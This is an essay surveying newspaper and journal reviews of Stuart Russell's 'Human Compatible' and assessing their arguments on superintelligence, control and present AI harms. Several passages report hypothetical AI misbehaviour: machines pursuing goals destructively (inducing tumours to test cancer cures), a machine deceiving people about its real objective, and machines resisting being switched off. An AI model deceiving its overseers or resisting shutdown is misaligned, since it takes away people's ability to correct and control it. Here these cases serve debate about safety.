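Naughton starts by writing that the biggest question about AI is what happens if people succeed in building superintelligent machines. He adds that this is one of four existential risks that the astronomer Martin Rees and his colleagues are studying at a Cambridge centre.

He then quotes I. J. Good, a mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

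Russell finds this plausible but unproven, because each improvement might be harder than the last. In a hypothetical case where every generation of machines is 50 per cent more capable than the one before, ten improvements make them about 58 times as capable as at the start. If the gain instead halves each time, from 50 per cent to 25 and then 12.5, they never reach two and a half times the starting level. Russell adds that slowing progress would affect human designers too. If a superhuman machine ran out of ways to improve itself, people would have run out sooner, and might never have built a superintelligent machine.

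Good warned about ultraintelligent machines, but his paper, written during the Cold War, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one soon. Russell remarks that people who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it. Naughton keeps the proviso, and says that it prompted Russell's book and supplied its subtitle. The proviso is slightly circular, since a machine that docile is already largely under control. Russell wants people to solve the control problem before such a machine exists.

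In his newspaper columns, Naughton applied the same material to existing institutions. The Observer's *We already know what it's like to live under Artificial Intelligences* begins with Good's sentence, including its proviso. Naughton says superintelligence will take "longer than you think", then argues that people have lived under superintelligent machines, in the form of corporations, since about 1600. He returned to the idea in *Worried about super-intelligent machines?*, an Observer column on Russell's BBC Reith Lectures. There he cited a 2016 memo in which a Facebook executive said that connecting people justified all the company's work on growth, including its "questionable contact importing practices".

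Russell had said much the same about the fossil-fuel industry in his interview with Thornhill. Naughton's version proves less than he suggests. He calls corporations superintelligent because their employees' combined IQ dwarfs that of ordinary people, but intelligence does not add up in this way, just as a thousand average chess players do not together play as well as a champion.

### What Russell's standing contributed

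Neither Poole nor Naughton is an AI researcher, so both had to take some of the book on trust. Naughton called Russell "an assiduous and conscientious scholar" in his review. In his column on the Reith Lectures, he called Russell an inspired choice of speaker because Russell was a world leader in AI who also believed that the field's current approach was profoundly dangerous.

That combination is a fair reason to listen, because Russell had spent his career in the field he criticised, and people who warn against their own profession usually have little to gain from it. His expertise is also directly relevant to some of his premises, such as the claim that learning algorithms will accept any reward they are given. It is less relevant to whether people would notice a failure in time, and other prominent researchers, including LeCun and Brooks, rejected his conclusion. Slate Star Codex was only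 half serious in arguing for deference to a distinguished scientist.

The publisher relied on Russell's authority more openly. In the opening pages of the Penguin paperback, the computer scientist Judea Pearl says that the book made him a convert and contrasts Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists". Rees welcomes a balanced appraisal from "a respected leading authority". The same pages quote Poole's words "brilliantly clear and fascinating" as if they described the whole book, but in his review they describe Russell's history of computing and his account of how hard true AI will be to build.

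Poole did not need Russell's authority to take the danger seriously, since his asteroid argument would apply even to a warning from a cult. He seems to have valued Russell more for his wide reading and reasoning than for his standing, which probably explains why Poole followed the argument about control as far as the remedy.

Poole was much harsher six years later, when he reviewed Tom Ough's book about people who study global catastrophes. In his Spectator review, *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), he wrote that fear of AI doom was probably "just another millennarian apocalypse cult", and he complained that nobody in the book seemed bothered by the harm that existing AI was doing to students and artists. This time he presented Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the spokesmen for the danger and did not mention Russell. Russell's absence may have made the idea easier to dismiss,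 although by then Poole was also angry about chatbots.

Poole also used the asteroid example against the argument it had once supported. He now ranked asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war as much more dangerous than AI, yet he compared using probabilities for one-off catastrophes to "blindfold darts". Ough thought that people alive today were relatively safe from natural catastrophes because these are so rare. Poole called this irrational, since one could happen tomorrow. That is possible, but if large asteroids strike about once in 100 million years, the chance of one in the next century is roughly one in a million. Poole had no comparable figure for AI, and if nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, he had no basis for ranking AI below asteroids.

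## Nature

David Leslie's review of *Human Compatible*, "Raging robots, hapless humans: the AI dystopia", appeared in the science journal *Nature* on 2 October 2019, six days before the book came out. It was the most hostile review in a major publication, and Book Marks, which sorts reviews by verdict, lists it under "Pan".

Leslie is an ethicist who works mainly on AI that people already use. In 2019 he was the Ethics Fellow in the public policy programme of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; CogX's conference biography, *David Leslie*, lists this post. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie*, he had taught at Princeton, Yale and Harvard, and his research interests include algorithmic accountability and the social effects of machine learning. He also wrote the British government's official guidance on responsible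 AI in the public sector, according to the university's *Queen Mary appoints key role for its Digital Environment Research Institute*.

Leslie discusses both ideas, though the published extracts from his review mention neither gorillas nor King Midas. On the gorilla problem, he doubts that a "second intelligent species" will ever arrive. He also picks out three of Russell's stories that illustrate the King Midas problem, in which a machine does what people asked and causes a disaster.

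### Praise for the chapter on misuse

Leslie calls the book "a major stride in AI studies", partly because of its emphasis on ethics. He writes that "at the book's heart" Russell discusses the misuses of AI incisively. The chapter on misuse is in the middle of the book and is the closest to Leslie's own work, but Russell says in his preface that he focuses in particular on the problem of control.

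That chapter probably appealed to him because its examples don't require superintelligence. Russell describes a warehouse worker who gets more done than her predecessors because robots bring her the bins, while algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. Russell writes that technology was supposed to raise people on top of a pyramid of machinery, but she is "already partly buried" in it. He also recalls a single computer glitch in April 2018 that delayed or cancelled fifteen thousand flights in Europe.

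Leslie complains that in this part of the book Russell neglects the good that AI was already doing in areas such as climate change, disease detection and disaster relief. The complaint is partly fair, since Russell gives about five pages to the benefits of AI, mostly those that future machines might bring. Russell is also impatient with people who answer any mention of risk by asking about the benefits, since nobody would build dangerous machines if there were none. But Leslie accepts the account of misuse, and he raises the benefits because he wants a fuller picture, not to dismiss the risks.

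### Whether a second intelligent species will arrive

The phrase "second intelligent species" comes from *The Economist*, not Russell, as he explains in his *IEEE Spectrum* article. The magazine's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ended by remarking that the implications of introducing such a species to Earth deserved "hard thinking". Russell quotes the remark to complain that hardly anyone was doing that thinking. The remark is about what would follow if such machines arrived, and is not a forecast that they will.

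Leslie writes that Russell "fails to convince" on this point, but Russell claims only that he has never heard a serious argument that any given level of machine intelligence is beyond human ingenuity. He does not try to prove that superintelligence will arrive. He concedes that such a limit is logically possible, but adds that being willing to bet the future of the human race on it is completely different. The Stanford-based One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence had stated in its first report that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell asked what evidence could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. It is a good question, but even if a better arrangement exists, people might never be able to find it.

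Leslie and Russell disagree about the burden of proof. Leslie wants reasons to believe in superintelligence before he worries about it, while Russell will worry until he has reasons to rule it out. Russell's rule seems better here, because wealthy companies were already trying to build superintelligence.

The word "species" also suggests living beings with ambitions, which makes the danger sound stranger than it is. Leslie ends his review by referring to "transcendent superintelligent creatures". Russell invites this reading when he compares machines to aliens and to the humans who displaced the gorillas. Yet he also writes that the danger comes from a machine's competence, and that consciousness makes no difference to it. If someone analyses a program and finds that it will carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that the program is conscious would not change the prediction.

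### Sixty years of failures

Leslie accuses Russell of rehearsing "more than 60 years of unanswered criticisms, intractable shortcomings and repeated failures". He is presumably counting from the 1956 summer programme at Dartmouth College, whose organisers had proposed that a carefully selected group of scientists could make a significant advance towards thinking machines in one summer.

Russell tells much of this history himself, including his field's failures. He quotes a 1973 report for the British government, which concluded that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. After a second wave of enthusiasm collapsed, his AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990, compared with more than 900 by 2019.

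These failures are good evidence that AI researchers forecast badly, but researchers have underestimated progress as well as overestimated it. Some experts had predicted that no machine would beat the world's best Go players until 2097, if ever, but AlphaGo did it in 2016 and 2017. The field's record therefore gives little support to any particular date for superintelligence, or to the claim that it will never arrive.

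"Unanswered" is also too strong. Alan Turing devoted much of his 1950 paper to answering arguments that machines could not think, though a critic may find his answers unconvincing. A year later he told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

Some of the supposedly intractable shortcomings that Russell listed have since disappeared. He wrote in 2019 that machines "cannot sustain an extended conversation", but anyone with a phone can now have one with a machine. This is a reason to distrust confident claims about what machines will never do, though it doesn't show that superintelligence will come.

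### Machines too foolish to be intelligent

Leslie's main argument is that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing the means to any given end. This is accurate. Russell judges both people and machines by how well their actions are likely to serve their goals. He counts perceiving, learning and inventing as parts of intelligence because they help people act successfully. By this standard even the bacterium *E. coli* shows a trace of intelligence, since it swims for longer when it senses more glucose and tumbles when it senses less. Russell finds the same idea in Aristotle, who remarked that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to.

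Economists express the idea as a formula. A rational agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*outcome* | *a*) × U(*outcome*)

P is the probability that the action leads to a given outcome, and U is the value that the agent places on that outcome. The formula doesn't specify what the agent ought to value, so an agent that values only gold can be perfectly rational.

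Leslie jokes that this will please "hoary behavioural economists". They are an odd choice, because they are best known for showing that people do not maximise expected utility, and Russell accepts their evidence. However, Daniel Kahneman, a founder of behavioural economics, did praise the book. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023) quotes him calling it "the most important book I have read in quite some time".

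From the definition, Leslie's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Russell defines intelligence as success in achieving objectives, whatever they are.
2. By that definition, a highly intelligent machine could roast the family cat to feed a hungry child, give every human tumours in order to find a cure for cancer, or suffocate humanity to make the oceans less acidic.
3. Nothing that behaved like this would be intelligent. "One struggles to identify any intelligence here," Leslie writes.
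4. The definition therefore leads to absurdity, and so does the fear of a machine that is both brilliant and disastrous.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, made a similar argument in *The New York Times* later that month.

Leslie presents all three machines as superintelligent, but the robot that cooks the cat is not. Russell introduces it in chapter 7 as an ordinary household robot of the future, just after writing that the "stupidity and limited scope" of AI systems has protected people so far. Leslie is right that this robot is stupid, and Russell would agree. Thornhill also used the example in his *Financial Times* column.

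The cancer machine is much more capable. Cancer kills someone every 3.5 seconds, so the machine's owners ask for a cure as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the entire biomedical literature and identified millions of untested compounds that might work. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in everyone alive, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. The machine in the ocean story invents a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

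It is hard to deny that these machines are intelligent in some sense, even if a reader finds them monstrous, when one has absorbed all of medicine in an afternoon and the other has outdone every chemist who ever lived. Leslie can reserve the word "intelligent" for beings with good judgment, but then the third step becomes true by definition. Nothing follows about safety, because the ocean machine would still leave people short of oxygen if they called it "competent" instead.

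### Understanding people and caring about them

Russell does not seem to have replied to Leslie in print, though he had an opportunity in the 2023 reissue, for which he wrote a new afterword on developments since 2019. He had already answered the argument in chapter 6, which deals with Rodney Brooks's version of it and with another from Steven Pinker, who could not believe in an AI "so brilliant" that it could rewire brains, "yet so imbecilic" that it caused havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

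Russell answers that the machine need not misunderstand anything. A machine that had read all the biomedical literature would have read about medical ethics too, so it would know that trials require consent and that people would be horrified to find they had tumours. It could use these facts to predict what people would do, but they would give it no reason to stop, because its goal was to find a cure quickly and nobody had included consent in that goal. In the standard model, Russell writes, nothing makes a machine "care about goals it's not told to care about".

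The same gap exists in people. Russell points out that criminologists study the motives of criminals without becoming criminals themselves. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, but it did so by giving people a taste for things such as food and sex, and those tastes don't always lead to reproduction. Russell mentions people who play video games for eighteen hours a day, which is unlikely to help them reproduce. They could understand evolution perfectly and still keep playing.

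Russell also borrows an argument from Hume, who held that nobody can deduce what ought to be done from facts alone. Someone who studied a chessboard and its pieces could not discover that the aim is checkmate, because people can use the same set to play suicide chess, in which the aim is to lose. If a clever machine could find the right goal by observing the world, Russell adds, that goal would have to suit every species, including *Thiobacillus ferrooxidans*, a bacterium that eats iron and might do well on a planet covered in paperclips. He suspects that people who expect greater intelligence to bring nobler aims may be thinking of themselves.

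Understanding what people want could even make a badly designed machine more dangerous. Russell suggests that such a machine might deceive people into thinking they had given it a reasonable goal, so that it had time to achieve its actual one. To do that, it would need to know very well what they wanted. Russell also blames great harm on the algorithms that choose items for social media, though they do not know in any meaningful sense that humans exist. He does so partly in the chapter on misuse that Leslie praised.

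Still, Leslie's argument exposes a weakness in the stories. They read as if the machine were taking a verbal instruction literally. A machine that can follow a medical paper can surely work out what people mean by "cure cancer", and if its goal were to do what they meant, it would not give anyone tumours. Pinker made this point when he wrote that interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence.

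But designers would have to give the machine that goal. In the standard model, a machine maximises whatever reward its designers have specified, so it could work out what people mean without trying to do it. A machine designed to do what people mean would be close to the one Russell proposes. Leslie's argument therefore gives good reason to think that a well-designed machine would not behave as in the stories, which Russell himself calls "unsubtle", but not that designers will build such a machine without trying.

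Russell concedes more to his critics on this point than Leslie's review suggests. He writes that it does seem stupid for a machine to ignore obvious signs of human displeasure. He thinks this is because people usually care about one another's preferences and know that they don't know all of them. He wants to build both characteristics into machines. Many very able people in history have cared little about what anyone else wanted, which counts against Leslie's apparent view that anything truly intelligent would already have both characteristics.

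Stefan Schubert, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, quoted this part of the review online. He called the review "hostile" and said briefly that he disagreed.

### Intelligence as an engineering problem

Leslie also accuses Russell of techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social or moral problems. He writes that Russell treats intelligence as an "engineering problem", when it is "a constraining dimension of the human condition" and demands constant self-criticism.

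If this means that only a being with a human life can be intelligent, it is another restriction on the use of a word. The charge is more interesting as a complaint about priorities, and some passages in the book support it. Russell writes that good intentions, education, industry codes of conduct, legislation and economic incentives "are not enough", because all of them often fail. He prefers mathematical proof. At the end of chapter 7 he says that AI researchers' most important task is to design systems that are, as far as possible, provably safe, and that only then will it "make sense to attempt general regulation of AI". Leslie had written AI guidance that public bodies could use straight away, so he had good reason to object to that order.

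Russell acknowledges, however, that proofs have limits, and he describes "provably beneficial" as "an aspiration rather than a promise". He compares proofs to a structural engineer's calculations for a perfectly rigid beam. No such beam exists, but a good engineer knows when the results will still hold for a real one. Theorems about beneficial machines usually assume a perfectly rational human, and Russell thinks this assumption is probably much worse than the rigid beam. He also warns that in computer security, experts can prove that a system encrypts a password safely, yet an attacker may still recover it by listening to the keyboard.

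Leslie's point about self-criticism is harder to answer. People can ask whether the things they want are worth wanting, and Russell's definition of intelligence has no obvious place for that question. His proposed machines are uncertain whether they have correctly identified people's preferences, but they leave it to people to decide whether those preferences are any good.

### Who needs controlling

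Leslie grants that the book sounds "an important alarm bell", though not the one Russell intended. In his view the real control problem is "reining in the triumphalist creators" of increasingly autonomous AI, who work from a misguided definition of intelligence "that Russell himself champions".

That last accusation is at best half right. Soon after giving the definition, Russell writes that "we don't want machines that are intelligent in this sense". He wants researchers to aim for beneficial machines, whose actions achieve people's objectives instead of the machines' own. In *IEEE Spectrum*, he calls the standard model "simply bad engineering". He makes much the same complaint as Leslie about the same researchers, and includes himself among those who never properly examined the model.

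Leslie had some excuse for the mistake. In his first chapter Russell blames the trouble on "the way we have understood intelligence itself", which sounds like a rejection of the definition, but in chapter 6 he relies on that definition to argue that a clever machine can have almost any goal. The two passages are consistent if he means that the definition correctly describes what a capable machine does but is a bad guide to what people should build. He could have said so more plainly, and the ambiguity may be part of what Leslie found "dizzyingly inconsistent".

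Controlling the people who build AI and controlling the machines are different tasks, and each depends on the other. A regulator with complete power over every AI company would still need to know which designs were safe, and a well-meaning company can accidentally give a machine the wrong goal. A safe design also won't help if companies can make more money by ignoring it.

Russell describes the race to sell self-driving cars, in which careful engineering seemed to matter less than "snazzy demos". He quotes the biologist Paul Berg, who warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late to regulate it. He also cites an example of successful restraint in biology, where American research funders refused to pay for work on heritable changes to the human genome and more than fifty countries later banned such changes.

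But Russell does not want that kind of restraint for AI. He responds to the idea of banning research on general-purpose systems by asking, "How dare anyone tell me what I can and cannot think about?" He may be partly joking, and he also gives practical reasons. The technology has enormous economic value, and progress comes largely from mathematical ideas on whiteboards, which nobody could identify in advance and forbid. Still, this is the attitude that worries Leslie, and Russell's remedy depends on researchers who share that attitude agreeing to rebuild their field.

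Leslie's conclusion conflicts with Russell's only because Leslie adds that superintelligence is not the real problem. If he is right, governing the people who build AI may be enough. Otherwise, someone will also have to work out what those people can safely build.

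## Physics Today and Times Higher Education

Kanta Dihal, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Physics Today* on 1 February 2020, also wanted to hear less about superintelligence and more about the AI that people already use. She objected that too many people were writing about superintelligence, but unlike Leslie, she did not argue that it would never arrive. John Gilbey, who taught computer science at Aberystwyth University in Wales, reviewed the book for *Times Higher Education* on 12 December 2019. He seemed more willing to believe that machines might displace humanity, and he did not complain about how much attention Russell gave that possibility.

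Dihal led the Global AI Narratives project at the University of Cambridge and was co-editing a history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines. She and two colleagues had already examined the stories told about AI in Britain. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), they found four optimistic and four pessimistic themes, and the stories often evoked anxiety.

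### A Terminator headline

Her review opens with Russell's off-the-record remark at the World Economic Forum that superintelligence might come within his children's lifetime. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The *Daily Telegraph* named him anyway, in an article with pictures of "rampaging Terminator robots".

Russell gave this guess openly in an interview with Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of conversations with AI researchers. He told Ford that he sometimes says this "when pressed", and that he was hedging, since life-extension technology might let his children live a very long time. He also said that predicting a date for the necessary breakthroughs felt futile.

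The pictures probably did more harm than the leak. A Terminator sets out to kill people, but the machines Russell worries about have no malice. A reader who knows his argument only from such pictures may dismiss it because machines don't hate, though Russell never said they would. Dihal blames media hyperbole for making it hard for experts to discuss the danger seriously, and she admires Russell for taking the headlines calmly. She finds his book more practical than earlier ones on the subject, such as Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which she thinks is mostly about ways superintelligence might be horrible.

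### One word in a definition

Dihal thought the book gave one of the clearest explanations of the ideas behind AI. She singled out the passages on inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell pioneered in 1998, and noted that he explains it without boasting. In this reversal of ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. If someone walks past one café every morning to reach another farther away, the machine can infer that this person cares about something besides distance, perhaps the coffee or the price. Russell's proposed machines need such a method because they have to learn people's preferences from their behaviour.

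Dihal was less happy with Russell's definition of a beneficial machine, which she expected to cause "head-scratching". Russell considers a machine beneficial to the extent that people can expect its actions to "achieve our objectives". Dihal calls this a confusing utilitarian view, better suited to programming than to human behaviour.

She wrongly introduces the sentence as Russell's definition of intelligence. His definition of an intelligent machine ends with "their objectives", and he changes "their" to "our" to define a beneficial one. That change is the book's main proposal, so confusing the two definitions hides what Russell wants researchers to do differently.

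"Utilitarian" is only partly right too. Utilitarians want to maximise the total well-being of everyone, but the definition has no rule for weighing one person against another, and a machine that served a single owner could satisfy it. Russell turns to utilitarian ideas later, when he considers a machine that must serve many people with conflicting wishes. Dihal's doubt about human behaviour is better founded, and Russell shares it, since people often act against their own preferences.

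### An argument about priorities

Dihal found Russell surprisingly funny and quoted his warning about "the rapid rate of innovation in the malfeasance sector". She then moved from praising his writing to her main complaint, that too many people write about superintelligence instead of "more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". Algorithmic injustice occurs when software treats some groups unfairly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) gives the example of a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients.

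A scholar of stories has particular reason to worry that a good story can make a risk seem greater than it is. In the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one participant said that Bostrom and Tegmark have such wonderful stories that superintelligence becomes "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Dihal also mentions driverless cars that depend on servers that use a lot of electricity, and says that the growth of existing AI threatens the climate and people's safety and privacy. She thinks today's children are in more danger of "rubbing sticks together for fire" after catastrophic global warming or a world war than of being harmed by superintelligence.

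Dihal argues that because attention and money are limited, most of the effort should go to dangers that are nearer or more likely. This argument can be sound even if superintelligence is a real danger. If someone proved that superintelligence would arrive in 2090, Leslie would lose his main reason for dismissing the problem, but Dihal could still say that climate change and unfair algorithms should come first.

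AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, has made a similar argument more recently. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously. They object that the schools of thought most concerned with those risks receive what AlgorithmWatch's website calls "outsized resources".

People easily move from arguing that AI's present risks deserve priority to assuming that its existential risks aren't real. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial in which the editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That could be a claim about priorities, but they also contrasted existential risks with "actual risks", which assumes that the existential ones are not actual.

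Dihal avoids this mistake and says how much attention she would allow the problem. Russell ends his chapter on the debate with the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both say nobody should panic and a couple of bright people should start work on the problem, but in a different order. Dihal, who calls herself a sceptic, would also let some clever people work on it, but stresses that she means only "a few".

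Whether a few are enough depends on how many there are already. Suppose that present harms are ten times as serious as the risk from superintelligence, and that 1,000 people work on them while 10 work on superintelligence. Suppose also that each doubling of the workforce does equally good work in proportion to the size of the problem. The value of adding one more person is then roughly proportional to

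seriousness of the problem ÷ number of people already working on it

This comes to 10/1,000, or 0.01, for present harms and 1/10, or 0.1, for superintelligence. The newcomer does ten times as much good on superintelligence, the smaller problem, because so few people work on it. The best division of all 1,010 people would put about 92 on superintelligence and the rest on present harms. On these invented figures, Dihal would be right that most people should work on present harms, but wrong that a few are enough for superintelligence.

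In 2020, Dihal's complaint fitted writers of popular books better than it fitted researchers. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences by their main subject. Only 0.5 per cent of the papers accepted in 2020 were about AI safety, or roughly 35 of 6,946. By 2025 the share had risen to 6.4 per cent, or about 1,290 of 20,160. Even these figures overstate the work on superintelligence, because the category includes research on preventing misuse.

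### Whether one worry displaces another

Dihal assumes, without saying so, that attention to superintelligence reduces attention to other dangers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, describe this as a claim about finite talent, funding and attention. Dihal offers no evidence for it, and little was available in 2020.

The most direct test came later, when Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms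 or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were and how large their impact would be. The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

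| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
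| Impact if they happen (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes is in the direction that Dihal's premise predicts. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in every group also considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The paper's title is slightly stronger than that one result justifies, but the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses.

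The experiments are weaker evidence about Dihal's complaint, because a participant can rate two dangers highly at once, while a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Research on the COVID-19 pandemic also suggests that people can pay less attention to a problem without worrying less about it. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports on a survey of 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. It found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues,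 2023) used surveys, news and Twitter posts from the United States, Italy and China. It found that attention to climate change fell as the pandemic took hold, but worry about it did not.

This result partly supports Dihal, because she was writing about attention. But a pandemic distracts people far more than a run of books about superintelligence does. Climate change and a virus are also separate subjects, whereas a journalist who becomes interested in AI because of extinction risk may go on to write about biased software.

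In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found what they call the Distraction Argument largely unsupported. They point out that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady while talk of extinction increased. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. They acknowledge some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might do nothing about existential risk. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. Much of their rebuttal concerns claims that Dihal doesn't make, such as that talk of extinction attracts investment or helps technology executives dominate policy.

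The conference papers are evidence against the simplest version of her premise, because the conferences devoted to ethics and society grew from 138 papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025, slightly faster than the total. Silva and Oduro believe that safety has overshadowed ethics, and their figures do show that safety papers came to outnumber ethics papers. Ethics research might have grown even faster without competition from safety, but a count of papers cannot settle that. The count does show that safety research is a poor substitute for the work Dihal wanted. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

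### Gilbey's middle ground

Gilbey's short review discusses weapons, surveillance and the displacement of humanity without treating them as competing concerns. He begins with a seminar he attended in Silicon Valley ten years earlier, where an elderly professor and a billionaire entrepreneur had wildly different expectations of AI. By 2019, he writes, private investors were pouring money into a largely unregulated field, and most people had little control over the consequences.

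He takes Russell's central question to be whether people are building an intelligence that will support human ambitions or one that will inevitably reinforce its own goals "and so ultimately out-evolve us". He doesn't dispute that the second could happen. But "its own goals" is misleading, because in Russell's account people supply the dangerous goal. "Inevitably" is also too strong, because the last part of the book describes machines that would behave differently.

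Gilbey says that Russell chooses a "well-argued middle ground". He writes that it would be unwise not to develop AI for medical diagnosis, but that autonomous weapons and "massive surveillance grids" need more fundamental consideration across society. Sorting AI by its uses is a sensible way to deal with misuse, since governments can ban a weapon and still allow a scanner. It does much less to prevent loss of control, which can begin with a use that everyone approves of, such as the medical research in which Russell's hypothetical machine gives people tumours.

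Gilbey also reports the book's warning that humanity could lose its autonomy to a global AI "that we have lost the ability to manage", and says the remedy is likely to be cultural. A cultural remedy suits enfeeblement, the danger in Forster's *The Machine Stops*, which Gilbey mentions. It suits loss of control less well, although an informed public could press companies to choose a safer design before any machine learned to stop people from switching it off.

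The cultural remedy would need its own research. Russell told Ford that the science and engineering behind a mobile phone had probably cost about a trillion dollars, while people spend almost nothing on understanding how to live interesting and fulfilling lives, a subject with no degree programmes and very few journals. He imagined an economy in which machines provide most goods and people earn their living by teaching, coaching or consoling one another. Gilbey calls for "engagement, education and deliberation" but doesn't say what anyone would teach.

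### Without gorillas or Midas

Neither reviewer mentions gorillas or King Midas. Gilbey's "out-evolve us" keeps the conclusion of the gorilla problem and its evolutionary setting, but his readers don't learn that gorillas have already lost control of their future to a more intelligent species. Dihal keeps less of the idea. She defines superintelligence as technology that would surpass human intellectual capabilities, but doesn't explain why this might give it power over people.

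Dihal leaves out the King Midas problem and keeps only its solution, that machines should achieve "our objectives". A reader who has never heard of a machine carrying out a badly chosen wish may wonder why this needs saying, which probably makes the definition seem odder than it is. Gilbey mentions machines whose goals conflict with human ones, but leaves out the human mistake that Midas represents. He had room for Asimov's Laws of Robotics and the *Dune* novels, so lack of space was not the only reason. Both reviewers also omit the off-switch problem, so their readers could reasonably ask why people wouldn't just turn a dangerous machine off.

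## The Times and the religious press

James McConnachie and Mark Vernon both quoted Russell's remark about consciousness (having experiences, such as feeling pain) that "we really do know nothing, so I'm going to say nothing". McConnachie thought Russell was avoiding the biggest problem. Vernon, who reviewed the book for the *Church Times* on 29 November 2019, cited the remark as an example of Russell's lack of hype. AI and Faith's reviewer mentioned consciousness only in a parenthesis.

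### A review in the Sunday paper

McConnachie's review of 6 October 2019 is on the website of *The Times*, but it almost certainly ran in *The Sunday Times*, which shares the site. That day was a Sunday, when *The Times* does not publish. According to his LibraryThing author profile, McConnachie has reviewed esoteric history and popular science for the Sunday paper every fortnight since 2008. The publisher's description of the paperback on NetGalley also attributes the words "Fascinating and significant", which nearly match McConnachie's, to *The Sunday Times*.

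McConnachie studied English at Oxford, wrote *The Rough Guide to Conspiracy Theories* and edits the journal of the Society of Authors. He read the book as an experienced general reader. In the extract on Book Marks, he calls it "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs". He found the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy.

Both complaints have some basis. Within seven pages of the second chapter, Russell goes from the tentacles of bacteria to the Baldwin effect, a theory of how learning speeds up evolution, which he explains with a six-digit genetic code. In between, he covers consciousness in about a page. The word "urgently" suggests that McConnachie took the subject seriously, and the review's headline called the book a "chilling warning". But the published extracts don't show how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and they don't mention Russell's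 examples of gorillas and King Midas.

### Purposes of their own

Russell also claims that "no behaviour has consciousness as a prerequisite". McConnachie half accepts this ("No behaviour, maybe"), but replies that consciousness might be crucial if machines are to have purposes, and not "merely mimic or obey human purposefulness". As an objection to Russell's warning, the argument would run like this:

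1. A machine threatens humanity only if it has purposes of its own.
2. Having a purpose, as opposed to imitating or obeying someone else's, may require consciousness.
3. Nobody knows whether a machine can be conscious.
4. Nobody can therefore judge the threat without settling the question that Russell leaves out.

McConnachie wrote only that consciousness "might be crucial", and he may have been pointing out a gap in the book's philosophy rather than trying to reassure anyone.

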